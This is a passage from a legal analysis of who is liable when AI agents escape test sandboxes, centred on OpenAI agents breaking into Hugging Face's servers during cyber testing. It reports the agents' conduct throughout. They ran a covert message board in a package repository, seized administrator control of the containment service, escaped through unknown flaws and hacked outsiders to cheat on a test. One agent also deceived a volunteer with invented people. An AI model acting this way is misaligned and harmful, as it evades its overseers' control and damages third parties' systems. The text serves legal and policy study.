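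That history is a problem for the most common argument that OpenAI broke the law. Cohen and colleagues argue that, because (a)(5)(B) has a recklessness standard, a company could be liable if it runs a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. But recklessness in (a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* objects that even the offences aimed at carelessness require intentional access first.

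Burglary works in a similar way. A burglar who carelessly breaks a vase makes his crime worse. But if a man neglects his fence and his dog gets into a neighbor's house and breaks a vase, he isn't a burglar, however bad the fence was.

### Whose access was intentional?

The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and in August the Ninth Circuit read that word as covering people and companies, not AI agents. That reading excludes the agents, even though they are the obvious candidates because they entered Hugging Face's servers as a means to an end. A company's intention normally has to come from an employee, and no public evidence suggests that any employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face or knew at the time that they had.

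A prosecutor might try to argue both that the agents were OpenAI's tools, so their access was OpenAI's, and that the agents were trying to get in, so the access was intentional.

The argument about tools is fairly good. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity partly because the company's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Ropes & Gray's *Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that future cases may depend on whose machine contacts the outside server. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections for the same reason. OpenAI's agents had no outside user and worked from OpenAI's own machines, although they relayed some commands through other people's machines. OpenAI is therefore in a worse position than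 Perplexity on access.

The two arguments conflict, however. If the agent is a tool like a crowbar, any intention has to come from the person using it. If the agent has its own intention, the prosecutor needs a rule that attributes it to the company, and the law has such a rule for employees but not for software. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, points out that OpenAI would have to pay if a human employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, but AI systems are not employees. On criminal liability, Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, similarly expects an agent's intention to be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026).

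The doctrine of innocent agency, which Hallevy uses in his first model, doesn't fill this gap. Section 2(b) of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who "willfully causes" another's act as if he had done it himself. But the section attributes only the act to that person, who must still have the required state of mind himself. OpenAI's testers wanted their agents to stay in the sandbox.

A prosecutor also cannot rely on OpenAI's intention that its agents break into their assigned test programs. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another, so a man who tries to kill his brother but kills a neighbour instead is still guilty of murder. But OpenAI had authorized the attacks on the test programs, so there was no unlawful intention to transfer. Its position is more like that of someone who shoots at a paper target and hits a passer-by. The shooter may have committed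 a serious crime, but only because the law has separate offences for killing or injuring people recklessly. The CFAA has no equivalent offence for reckless access.

### The Morris comparison

People who think OpenAI could be guilty often cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread from computer to computer by itself. He wanted to show that network security was poor, and he tried to design the program so it wouldn't slow the machines down. But it copied itself much faster than he expected and disabled university, government and military computers. He and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the network was too congested for the message to help much.

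On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The court disagreed, holding that "intentionally", in the version of the Act then in force, applied to the access and not to the harm. According to Harvard Law School's *We don’t know what the risks are*, his sentence was three years' probation, several hundred hours of community service and a fine.

The case helps prosecutors. The court treated the break-ins as Morris's own, even though he didn't choose the individual computers his program entered. He was guilty even though he tried to prevent the damage, and his research purpose was no defence. The same reasoning would apply to a company that deliberately released an agent to break into strangers' computers and then lost control of how much harm it did.

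OpenAI released nothing on purpose. Morris caused the damage by accident, but he wanted his program to enter computers he had no permission to use. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) obscures this main difference by describing him as having created his virus by accident. The cases would be comparable if he had built the program on a closed laboratory network and it had got out through a flaw he didn't know about. The court didn't decide a case like that, and its opinion relied on the Senate committee's explanation that the Act was for people with a clear intention to enter.

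Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which Porsche sent out a software update that damaged a customer's car. The court found that the customer had adequately alleged intent under the Act. But Porsche meant its update to reach the car, just as Morris meant his program to reach other people's computers, so neither case concerns software that reached systems its owner had tried to keep it out of.

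Techdirt adds that the lack of real damage helps the AI companies. This is a weak legal argument, because (a)(2) doesn't require damage and Hugging Face did have to rebuild machines. It may still affect whether a prosecutor thinks a case is worth bringing.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Recklessness would become important if a court did attribute the agents' access to OpenAI, or if Congress changed the Act. Because it requires awareness of the risk, the evidence has to show what particular people knew before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the chronology:

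| Date | What staff learned or decided | How a prosecutor might use it | How the defence might answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access | The company had learned that its isolation could fail | The team may not have told the people running cyber tests |
| 27 June | After an alert about scanning inside the research network, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using the package repository to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | Staff understood the misuse and let it continue | They investigated, and what they saw was inside OpenAI's own network |
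| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the repository, and took it offline | The agents had defeated a control on which the test depended | OpenAI reacted the same day and reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests | It restarted two days after finding a serious compromise | It had rebuilt the repository and blocked the routes it knew about |

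A prosecutor would focus on the 7 July restart. By then, people at OpenAI had seen agents get online, exchange messages and take over the shared service that was supposed to keep them offline. The agents' task was to exploit weaknesses in software, so it was foreseeable that they would find another one. The earlier warning that the Financial Times reported would strengthen the case, if it reached the people who ran the tests. OpenAI would probably have lost little by waiting a few weeks.

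The defence would reply that OpenAI didn't ignore the risk. It removed the login that all the agents had shared, limited the requests they could make and saw some early attempts to get online fail after the rebuild. The agents then got online again through a separate, previously unknown flaw. The legal news site Above the Law argues that removing a model's guardrails is standard practice in such tests, much as engineers crash cars to find out how safe they are. It says OpenAI clearly intended to keep the model contained, and concludes that the test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness.

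The crash-test comparison is a good argument that switching off the safeguards was not reckless in itself, but it is less helpful for defending the restart. If a test car had gone through the safety wall on Sunday, the engineers would need a good reason to think the wall would hold on Tuesday, and repairing the hole might not be enough. To find recklessness, though, a jury would also have to find a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, and a repair that turns out to be inadequate is usually just negligent.

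The staff had good reason to think that agents might get online again or compromise more of OpenAI's own network. Under (a)(5)(B), however, the prosecution would have to show that they were aware of a risk of damage to a computer the agents had no permission to enter, such as Hugging Face's. Staff could easily have inferred that risk from what they had seen, but the prosecution would have to show that someone actually did. On the public evidence, there is a reasonable case that people at OpenAI were reckless about the agents getting out, and a weaker case that they were reckless about damage to outsiders.

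OpenAI admits that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It already monitored some internal coding agents this way before July, so the precaution was feasible. These admissions support a finding of negligence more than one of recklessness, because they suggest that OpenAI should have thought of the precaution, whereas recklessness requires that it recognised the danger and accepted it.

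Nearly all the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigators agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew. OpenAI said the message board's existence and significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response, but this applies only to those leaders, and some responders had recognised the board on 27 June. A prosecutor who could demand internal messages might discover whether the warnings went further up the company than these responders.

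Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and who approved each reduction in safety controls, because a documented analysis can be a defence to recklessness. A memo that describes a danger helps the person who signed it if it also explains why the barriers are adequate. Otherwise, prosecutors can use it to prove that he knew of the danger.

Anthropic's staff have a stronger defense against a charge of recklessness. They believed the test environments were closed, and no public evidence shows that anyone had noticed otherwise before the company's review in July. A person can't consciously disregard a risk that hasn't occurred to them, so the case against the staff would be for negligence, which isn't a crime under the CFAA.

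### Wilful blindness and pooled knowledge

Under criminal law's rule of wilful blindness, a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. The Supreme Court borrowed this rule for a civil case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), in which a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

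The events OpenAI has disclosed don't fit this rule well, because its responders looked into the alerts in June and July and appear to have misjudged what they found. The rule would fit better if a manager had switched off the alerts or told the team not to check where the agents' traffic was going. Even then, wilful blindness only substitutes for knowledge, and the Act requires intentional access, which is probably a stricter requirement.

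A more disputed idea is that a company knows everything its employees know between them. It could matter a lot here, because one team had seen the internet access in May, some responders had seen the message board in June and others had found the compromise in July. Perhaps nobody who approved the restart knew all of it. (The agents, who had the message board, were rather better at sharing what they knew.)

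The leading case for pooling employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly used several smaller cheques to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash in a single visit, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. The appeals court approved, reasoning that a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing information among its staff. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to pool knowledge in a civil fraud case against a government contractor, Science Applications International Corporation. It objected that pooling could let a jury find a guilty mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge.

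Both courts have a point, but even the more generous rule would be of little help to a prosecutor of OpenAI. The prosecutor could combine facts known to different people, such as that the agents had been online and that they had taken over the repository, but recklessness also requires a decision to go ahead despite the danger. Three people who each know part of the danger haven't made that decision. In the bank's case, the jury had to find separately that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. A prosecutor would need similar evidence about OpenAI, for instance that its managers had been warned repeatedly that teams weren't passing on alerts and had done nothing.

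### English law

According to Mondaq's commentary, the word "person" in the Computer Misuse Act is an obstacle to applying the Act to these incidents. That obstacle applies to prosecuting the AI agent but not the company, because English law treats a company as a person. The difficulty in prosecuting the company is again proving the mental element.

Under section 1 of the Act, a person must intend to secure access to a program or data, or to enable somebody else to secure it, and must know at the time that the access is unauthorised. Under section 3, which covers impairing a computer, recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. Section 3 therefore has much the same structure as (a)(5)(B) of the American statute, except that it requires knowledge of the lack of permission where (a)(5)(B) requires intentional access.

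Section 3 is wider in one respect, because doing an act includes causing an act to be done. This makes it easier to treat what an agent did as the act of the people who started it. But the section still requires knowledge. As far as OpenAI's staff knew on 7 July, they were causing a test to be run on their own systems, which they were entitled to do.

The position might change once somebody learns that an agent is inside a stranger's computer and lets it continue. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, he had to take reasonable steps to deal with it once he knew about it. No court has applied this rule to an AI agent. If one did, the AI Security Institute's staff, who shut down every run within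 an hour of their alert, would fare better than a tester who kept watching out of curiosity.

Convicting a company has traditionally been harder in England than in the United States. An American federal court can convict a company based on what almost any employee did and knew, but English courts have generally required someone senior enough to count as the company's directing mind. Parliament began to widen this rule in 2023, starting with senior managers who commit fraud and other economic crimes. Under the traditional rule, what an on-call responder knew on 27 June would not be enough to convict the company.

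### The executive order and the lack of charges

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about five weeks before the break-in. According to Cohen and colleagues, section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. This includes "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully if someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

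The word "employing" suggests someone who sends an agent to hack, not someone who fails to contain it. Cohen and colleagues write that companies may now face exposure that "did not exist just a few months ago". That is true only of the likelihood of prosecution, because a president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue but can't remove the word "intentionally" from a statute.

Officials have said little to suggest that they want to prosecute a developer over the July incidents. As of 24 September, the FBI had not announced any investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create AI models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the developers in the main incidents fits that description. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that the Justice Department would investigate anyone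 associated with AI who violates criminal law.

Former prosecutors disagree about what the department could do. Michael Zweiback, who used to lead a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, told the same newspaper that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", and that prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of one. He may be right that they could open an investigation, but the CFAA's damage offences would still require them to show intentional access. Techdirt quotes a TechCrunch report that the department might be keener to bring charges if the agents had come from a Chinese company or had attacked critical infrastructure. That is plausible, but the elements of the crime would be the same.

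Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reported on 13 October that California's Attorney General had opened an inquiry but that nobody had filed criminal charges. Federal prosecutors may find some of the later disclosures harder to ignore. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) mentions reports that agents tried to hack the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The CFAA also punishes attempts, but a person can't attempt a crime by accident, so the same difficulty would arise.

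### Proposals to reach reckless developers

According to LawAI's summary of *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, by the lawyer Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026), there is a plausible argument for applying the CFAA to the recent incidents, but courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. The article recommends that prosecutors test the argument and that Congress amend the Act to cover developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorized access through AI agents.

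The rule of lenity would be a serious obstacle in a test case, because under it courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Ninth Circuit applies this rule to the CFAA even in civil cases, so that the statute's words mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Stockopedia reports that during the Perplexity hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent and said the law was "not really built" to consider AI. A prosecutor would have to persuade judges with similar doubts to read the CFAA more broadly against a criminal defendant. Losing might still be useful, because it would show Congress what the CFAA fails to cover.

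The proposed amendment is more promising because it would apply the recklessness test to the access itself. The jury could then consider whether the people who restarted OpenAI's tests on 7 July had consciously disregarded the risk that agents would break into somebody else's computers. OpenAI might be acquitted, but the jury would be deciding the right question. Anthropic's staff would probably have a good defence, as would a shopkeeper who asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier and has no idea that it might hack one.

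As a partial precedent, the CFAA made it a crime from 1994 to 1996 to knowingly send a program or command with reckless disregard of the risk that it would damage a computer, even without intentional access. But the sender had to know he was sending it, so the offence might not have covered an agent that left a sandbox without anyone noticing.

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a different proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy says company heads who don't develop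 AI responsibly should face prison. The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November.

As MeriTalk describes the bill, the agent must be reckless, rather than the person running it. If that matches the bill's text, a court would have to decide what an AI agent consciously disregarded, which is even harder than deciding what OpenAI's staff disregarded. Sokhansanj's version avoids this problem by requiring the developer or deployer to be reckless.

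The rule for developers is clearer but much stricter. "Had reason to know" is a negligence standard, and any company that tests its models for hacking ability will know what they can do. Guilt would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the company's safeguards were reasonable, and nobody has settled what reasonable containment is. One advantage of the wording is that a developer couldn't protect itself by not testing. But if the penalty is prison, requiring recklessness seems fairer, at least until developers have recognised standards to follow.

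## Who is responsible when nobody intended the escape?

A victim who seeks compensation for an escape often does not need to prove that anyone intended it. Civil courts order people to pay for harm caused by carelessness, and sometimes for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. The victim also only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

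### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, a company could avoid liability by giving a job to a program instead of a person. They would close this loophole with objective standards, which compare what a defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. They place responsibility on the people and companies that design, train, host or use the program, never on the program itself.

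The law already has two ways to hold people responsible for results they didn't intend. It can ascribe an intention, so that someone who knows a result is practically certain counts as having intended it, or it can set a standard of conduct, as negligence law does. Ayres and Balkin would use both. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people behind a program would have to take reasonable care.

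Ayres and Balkin compare these people to a principal, someone on whose behalf an agent acts. A principal can be liable for what the agent does in the course of the job. For example, an employer generally has to pay when its delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, even if it chose and trained him well. A principal can also be liable for its own carelessness in training or supervising the agent. Likewise, a company that hosts a program for others to use can be liable if it should have known the program might cause harm and did not make it reasonably safe.

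What Hugging Face would have to prove about the July break-in depends on whether a court treats OpenAI's agents like employees. If it does, Hugging Face would only have to show that the agents behaved wrongly on the job, and they broke into another company's servers to help them cheat on a test. If the complaint is about poor supervision, Hugging Face would have to show what OpenAI should have done differently. Ayres and Balkin write that people should not generally get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one, which favours the comparison with employees. But there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents, according to the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

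One objection is that the law requires intent for good reasons. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a man could not be convicted of making online threats without proof that he had some awareness that his messages were threatening. Justice Elena Kagan explained that people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of breaking the law by mistake. Ayres and Balkin accept this as a reason to protect people, but reply that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

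That is true of the program, but a company would have to pay for the damage. Suppose a small security firm uses an agent to check its customers' computers, and the agent gets into a computer that belongs to someone else. If liability requires intent, the firm is not liable. Under an objective standard, it may have to defend its precautions in court for years, and other firms may stop offering the service. Still, drivers, builders and surgeons all do useful work despite the same risk of being held liable. The objection is strong where the penalty is prison or the activity is speech, and much weaker where a company has to pay for damage to somebody else's computers.

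An objective standard also treats a company that carelessly let an agent out much like one that sent it to steal. The law can still add punishment for the company that intended the theft, as long as victims of the careless company can get compensation.

### How much care is reasonable?

The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) summarises the state's general rule of negligence, under which people are responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. The rule doesn't specify how much care is ordinary. A well-known way of deciding comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was away. A precaution is due if

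*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. This simple version assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it removes only part, *P* should be the reduction in probability.

Suppose a developer planning a hacking test could pay an outside team $50,000 to verify that the sandbox is closed. Suppose also that the check would lower the chance of an agent getting out and doing $2 million of damage to a stranger from 5% to 1%. The check would reduce the expected harm by 4% of $2 million, or $80,000. This is more than the check costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent.

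The developer could spend another $100,000 to build a separate laboratory for the test, with no connection to any other network. This would cut the remaining chance from 1% to 0.1%, but that reduces the expected harm by only $18,000, so the developer is not obliged to build the laboratory.

The answer depends on the probabilities, which change as people learn more. If agents had already taken over part of the test environment, as OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July, the developer might have to assume that the chance of an escape was still 10% after the check. If the laboratory would reduce that chance to 1%, it would cut expected harm by $180,000, and due care would now require it.

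The developer should also compare the cost of a check with the expected harm over all its runs, since one check can protect every run in the same environment. Suppose the chance of an escape is one in a million per run. The expected harm per run is then $2, which would not justify spending $50,000 on prevention. But Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs. Over that many independent runs, the chance of at least one escape would be about 13%, and the expected harm would be more than $260,000.

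Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the true probability that a new model will escape. The formula is still useful because a developer who applies it has to explain which precautions it rejected and why. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a similar comparison in a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the value of unsafe testing to society is less than the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and internet users.

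### Who bears the risk that remains?

In the example, a developer that pays for the check has taken reasonable care, but there is still a 1% chance of an escape. If an escape happens, the victim bears the loss under negligence, while under strict liability the developer pays however careful it was.

| Precautions | Cost to the developer | Expected harm to strangers | Total | Who bears the loss under negligence | Who bears it under strict liability |
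|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Developer | Developer |
| Check | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | Victim | Developer |
| Check and separate laboratory | $150,000 | $2,000 | $152,000 | Victim | Developer |

Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to pay for the check but not to build the laboratory. They can still lead to different decisions about whether to run the test at all, a point the economist Steven Shavell made about accidents in general in 1980. If the test is worth $60,000 to the developer, the developer will run it under negligence, because the only cost is $50,000 for the check. Under strict liability, the developer also expects to pay $20,000 in compensation, so it will cancel the test.

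Cancelling the test is right if it benefits only the developer, because the total cost is $70,000. But a test that reveals a dangerous ability may protect many people who pay nothing for it. A government that wanted both compensation and testing could make developers strictly liable and subsidise the most useful tests.

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, a rule related to *Rylands v Fletcher*. Under the American Law Institute's latest summary of the law, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Few organisations run hacking tests on highly capable agents with safeguards off. Reasonable care may also fail to stop those agents, because a check for known weaknesses can miss the kind of unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents found.

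The existing rule on dangerous activities requires physical harm, and copying data or stealing passwords causes none. A court would therefore probably not apply that rule to the July break-in, although a legislature could write a new one that covers it. Negligence has a similar limit, because American courts often reject claims by strangers who have lost only money.

The best argument for strict liability may be that victims have trouble getting evidence of negligence. To prove negligence, a victim has to find out what the developer knew and which precautions it considered, and most of the records belong to the developer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the records of the July incidents are spread among parties with different interests in how people interpret them. Under strict liability, the victim would need to prove only that the developer's agent caused the loss.

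A developer could insure against paying, but the insurer might not cover the loss. Leung and colleagues argue that an organisation keeps the risk of its own AI system unless it had an enforceable boundary, can reconstruct what the system did, and has a policy that covers that kind of loss. A developer with poor logs might therefore owe a victim $2 million and be unable to recover it from an insurer.

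### Suing under the hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" of the Act sue the violator for compensation and a court order (U.S. Code, *Title 18, § 1030*, subsection (g)). The victim has to sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

Because victims of an accidental escape must prove a "violation", they have to prove the same elements as a prosecutor. For the offence of obtaining information, they must show that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer. A lower standard of proof doesn't help much if nobody at OpenAI intended the access. Section 1030(g) also bars claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim might reply that OpenAI was careless in running its test rather than in designing a program, but would still have to prove a violation.

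The conduct must also involve one of five factors. Four are an effect on medical care, a physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. Most companies would rely on the fifth, a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The Act defines loss as any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring data, and any revenue lost because service was interrupted. A victim who relies only on the $5,000 factor can recover only economic damages.

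Courts disagree about whether the cost of an investigation counts as loss under the CFAA if the intruder damaged nothing. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court wrote that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. McCarthy, in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, explains that several district courts, especially in New York and northern California, took this to mean that an investigation counts only if it relates to such harm. In January 2026 a federal appeals court disagreed in *Moxie Pest Control v. Nielsen*. Moxie said a competitor had bribed its sales staff for password-protected data, and the court held that Moxie's investigation costs counted as loss even without technological harm.

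McCarthy objects that this makes the $5,000 requirement almost meaningless, because a company that hires a lawyer and an outside investigator can spend that much within hours. He worries that large websites will use the Act against researchers and journalists they dislike. His concern is reasonable when a visitor's access was arguably permitted, but less persuasive when an AI agent has broken into a company's live systems, because the company has to investigate to know whether anything was damaged.

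Hugging Face would probably qualify under either view, since the agents altered a private code repository and the company had to rebuild machines. The business that Anthropic's internal research model broke into would have a harder case. It hadn't noticed the intrusion, and if the model damaged nothing, the business might have lost only what it spent investigating after Anthropic told it.

Victims' losses can be added together to meet the $5,000 threshold, so 50 people who each spend $100 replacing stolen credentials could reach it. But each victim's compensation is decided separately. *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping* (2025) discusses Ryanair's case against Booking.com, in which the judge told the jury not to include costs that Ryanair itself had not borne.

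### The lawsuits in California

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources instead, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*.

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." The suit relies on California's computer access law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" somebody else's computer to be accessed. That wording fits a company that starts an agent better than the federal Act does, but the word "knowingly"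 is still an obstacle. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. Even if that is true, OpenAI may not have known that they would enter Hugging Face's servers.

LASST also has to show it is entitled to sue, since it says that no AI agent attacked it. It relies on California's unfair competition law, which since 2004 has generally required private claimants to show that they lost money or property themselves. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) adds that OpenAI is defending the suit vigorously, citing its published reports and a model it has held back.

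Bonta doesn't face the same difficulty because, as attorney general, he can enforce the unfair competition law without having lost anything. His lawsuit of 16 November also describes OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument concerns what OpenAI should have expected, so it doesn't depend on anyone having intended the break-in.

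OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That might be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant but would be a weak answer to a claim of negligence. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs had none. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

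The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the conduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, which would hardly influence a company of OpenAI's size. Having to change its practices and give up profits would matter much more. No court has yet ruled on the claims, and the remedies the state seeks might not compensate Hugging Face.

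### Handlers, guardians and place managers

People other than the developers could also have prevented these incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid divide the work of prevention using a theory from criminology, in which a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and nobody capable is there to stop it. A *handler* controls the offender, a *guardian* protects the target, and a *place manager* controls the setting. In a school playground, a parent who keeps hold of a child with a history of stealing is a handler, a child who watches her own bag is a guardian, and the teacher on duty is a place manager.

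Lemieux and Abouzeid find that all three forms of control failed in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI, as handler, had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, and its package repository let them out of the setting it was supposed to manage. Hugging Face, as a guardian, had monitoring that connected the signals of an attack but did not rate the alert serious enough to call in the staff on duty. At the AI Security Institute, the handler was weak because the institute had switched off safeguards, but human guardians prevented the harm.

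Their list of responsible parties doesn't include a software supplier such as JFrog, whose product OpenAI used for its package repository. A supplier doesn't control the setting, but it makes part of the fence. The table adds it to their scheme, with the main difficulty in making each party pay:

| Party | Control position | What it can do | Difficulty in making it pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Handler, and place manager of its own sandbox | Set feasible tasks, keep safeguards on, monitor agents and stop runs | Under negligence, the victim must prove carelessness |
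| Evaluation partner | Place manager | Close the test environment and state its scope | It may have relied on what the developer told it |
| Software supplier | None directly | Find and repair flaws in its product | It may not have known that customers would rely on the product to contain hacking agents |
| Platform, such as a package registry | Place manager | Check accounts and remove harmful material | It often has no legal duty to protect strangers from other users |
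| Victim | Guardian | Protect passwords and act on alerts | Its carelessness may reduce its compensation, but does not excuse the intruder |

Lemieux and Abouzeid give developers the main duty in most kinds of incident, and give an evaluation partner an equal share when it runs the environment that an agent escapes. They give the AI system no duty because it controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct. Training a model to stop safely, for instance, is the developer's job. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that its staff must pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes.

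They also observe that three of the incidents could have been prevented most cheaply at a platform or an outsider's server. But the cheapest precaution in one incident may not be the cheapest overall, so this may not be a good reason to make platforms responsible. An agent blocked by a stricter registry can try another, so every registry in the world would need the same protection, whereas a developer can protect them all by containing the agent.

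Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore separate the duty to prevent from blame and from legal liability. If a party can stop something, that is a reason to consider giving it a duty, but it doesn't prove that the party already has one. If the volunteer deceived by the institute's agent had accepted the agent's malicious code, he would have failed as a guardian, but it would still be unfair to blame him for trusting several invented people, and unreasonable to make him pay.

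Anthropic and Irregular can agree by contract which of them pays for a misconfigured environment, but their agreement doesn't bind the companies that Claude attacked. In California, a victim can generally recover all its economic losses from any one of several careless parties, so it doesn't have to work out who misunderstood whom. The careless parties then divide the cost among themselves.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

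In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers of a learning machine can't fully do either, and blaming the machine makes no sense, so there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible.

The July break-in is a poor example of an escape where nobody was careless, because OpenAI's staff had already seen agents get online and take over a shared service. They couldn't have predicted each step, but they only had to foresee the general kind of harm, just as a dog owner doesn't have to predict whom his dog will bite. A better example is the developer that paid for the check and whose agent then escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Nobody was careless, so under negligence law the victim bears the loss.

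One reply is that such a gap results from a choice of rules. Strict liability would make the developer pay even if nobody showed that it could have predicted the escape. California has a narrower rule, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could therefore try to blame JFrog, but it couldn't answer a claim simply by blaming its agents.

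The statute doesn't close the gap completely. A careful developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is much of what Matthias had in mind. Whether that defence works depends on how precisely the developer had to foresee the harm. It will rarely work in a case like July's if the developer only had to foresee that an agent trained to hack might hack a stranger, but it would often work if the developer had to foresee the particular flaw.

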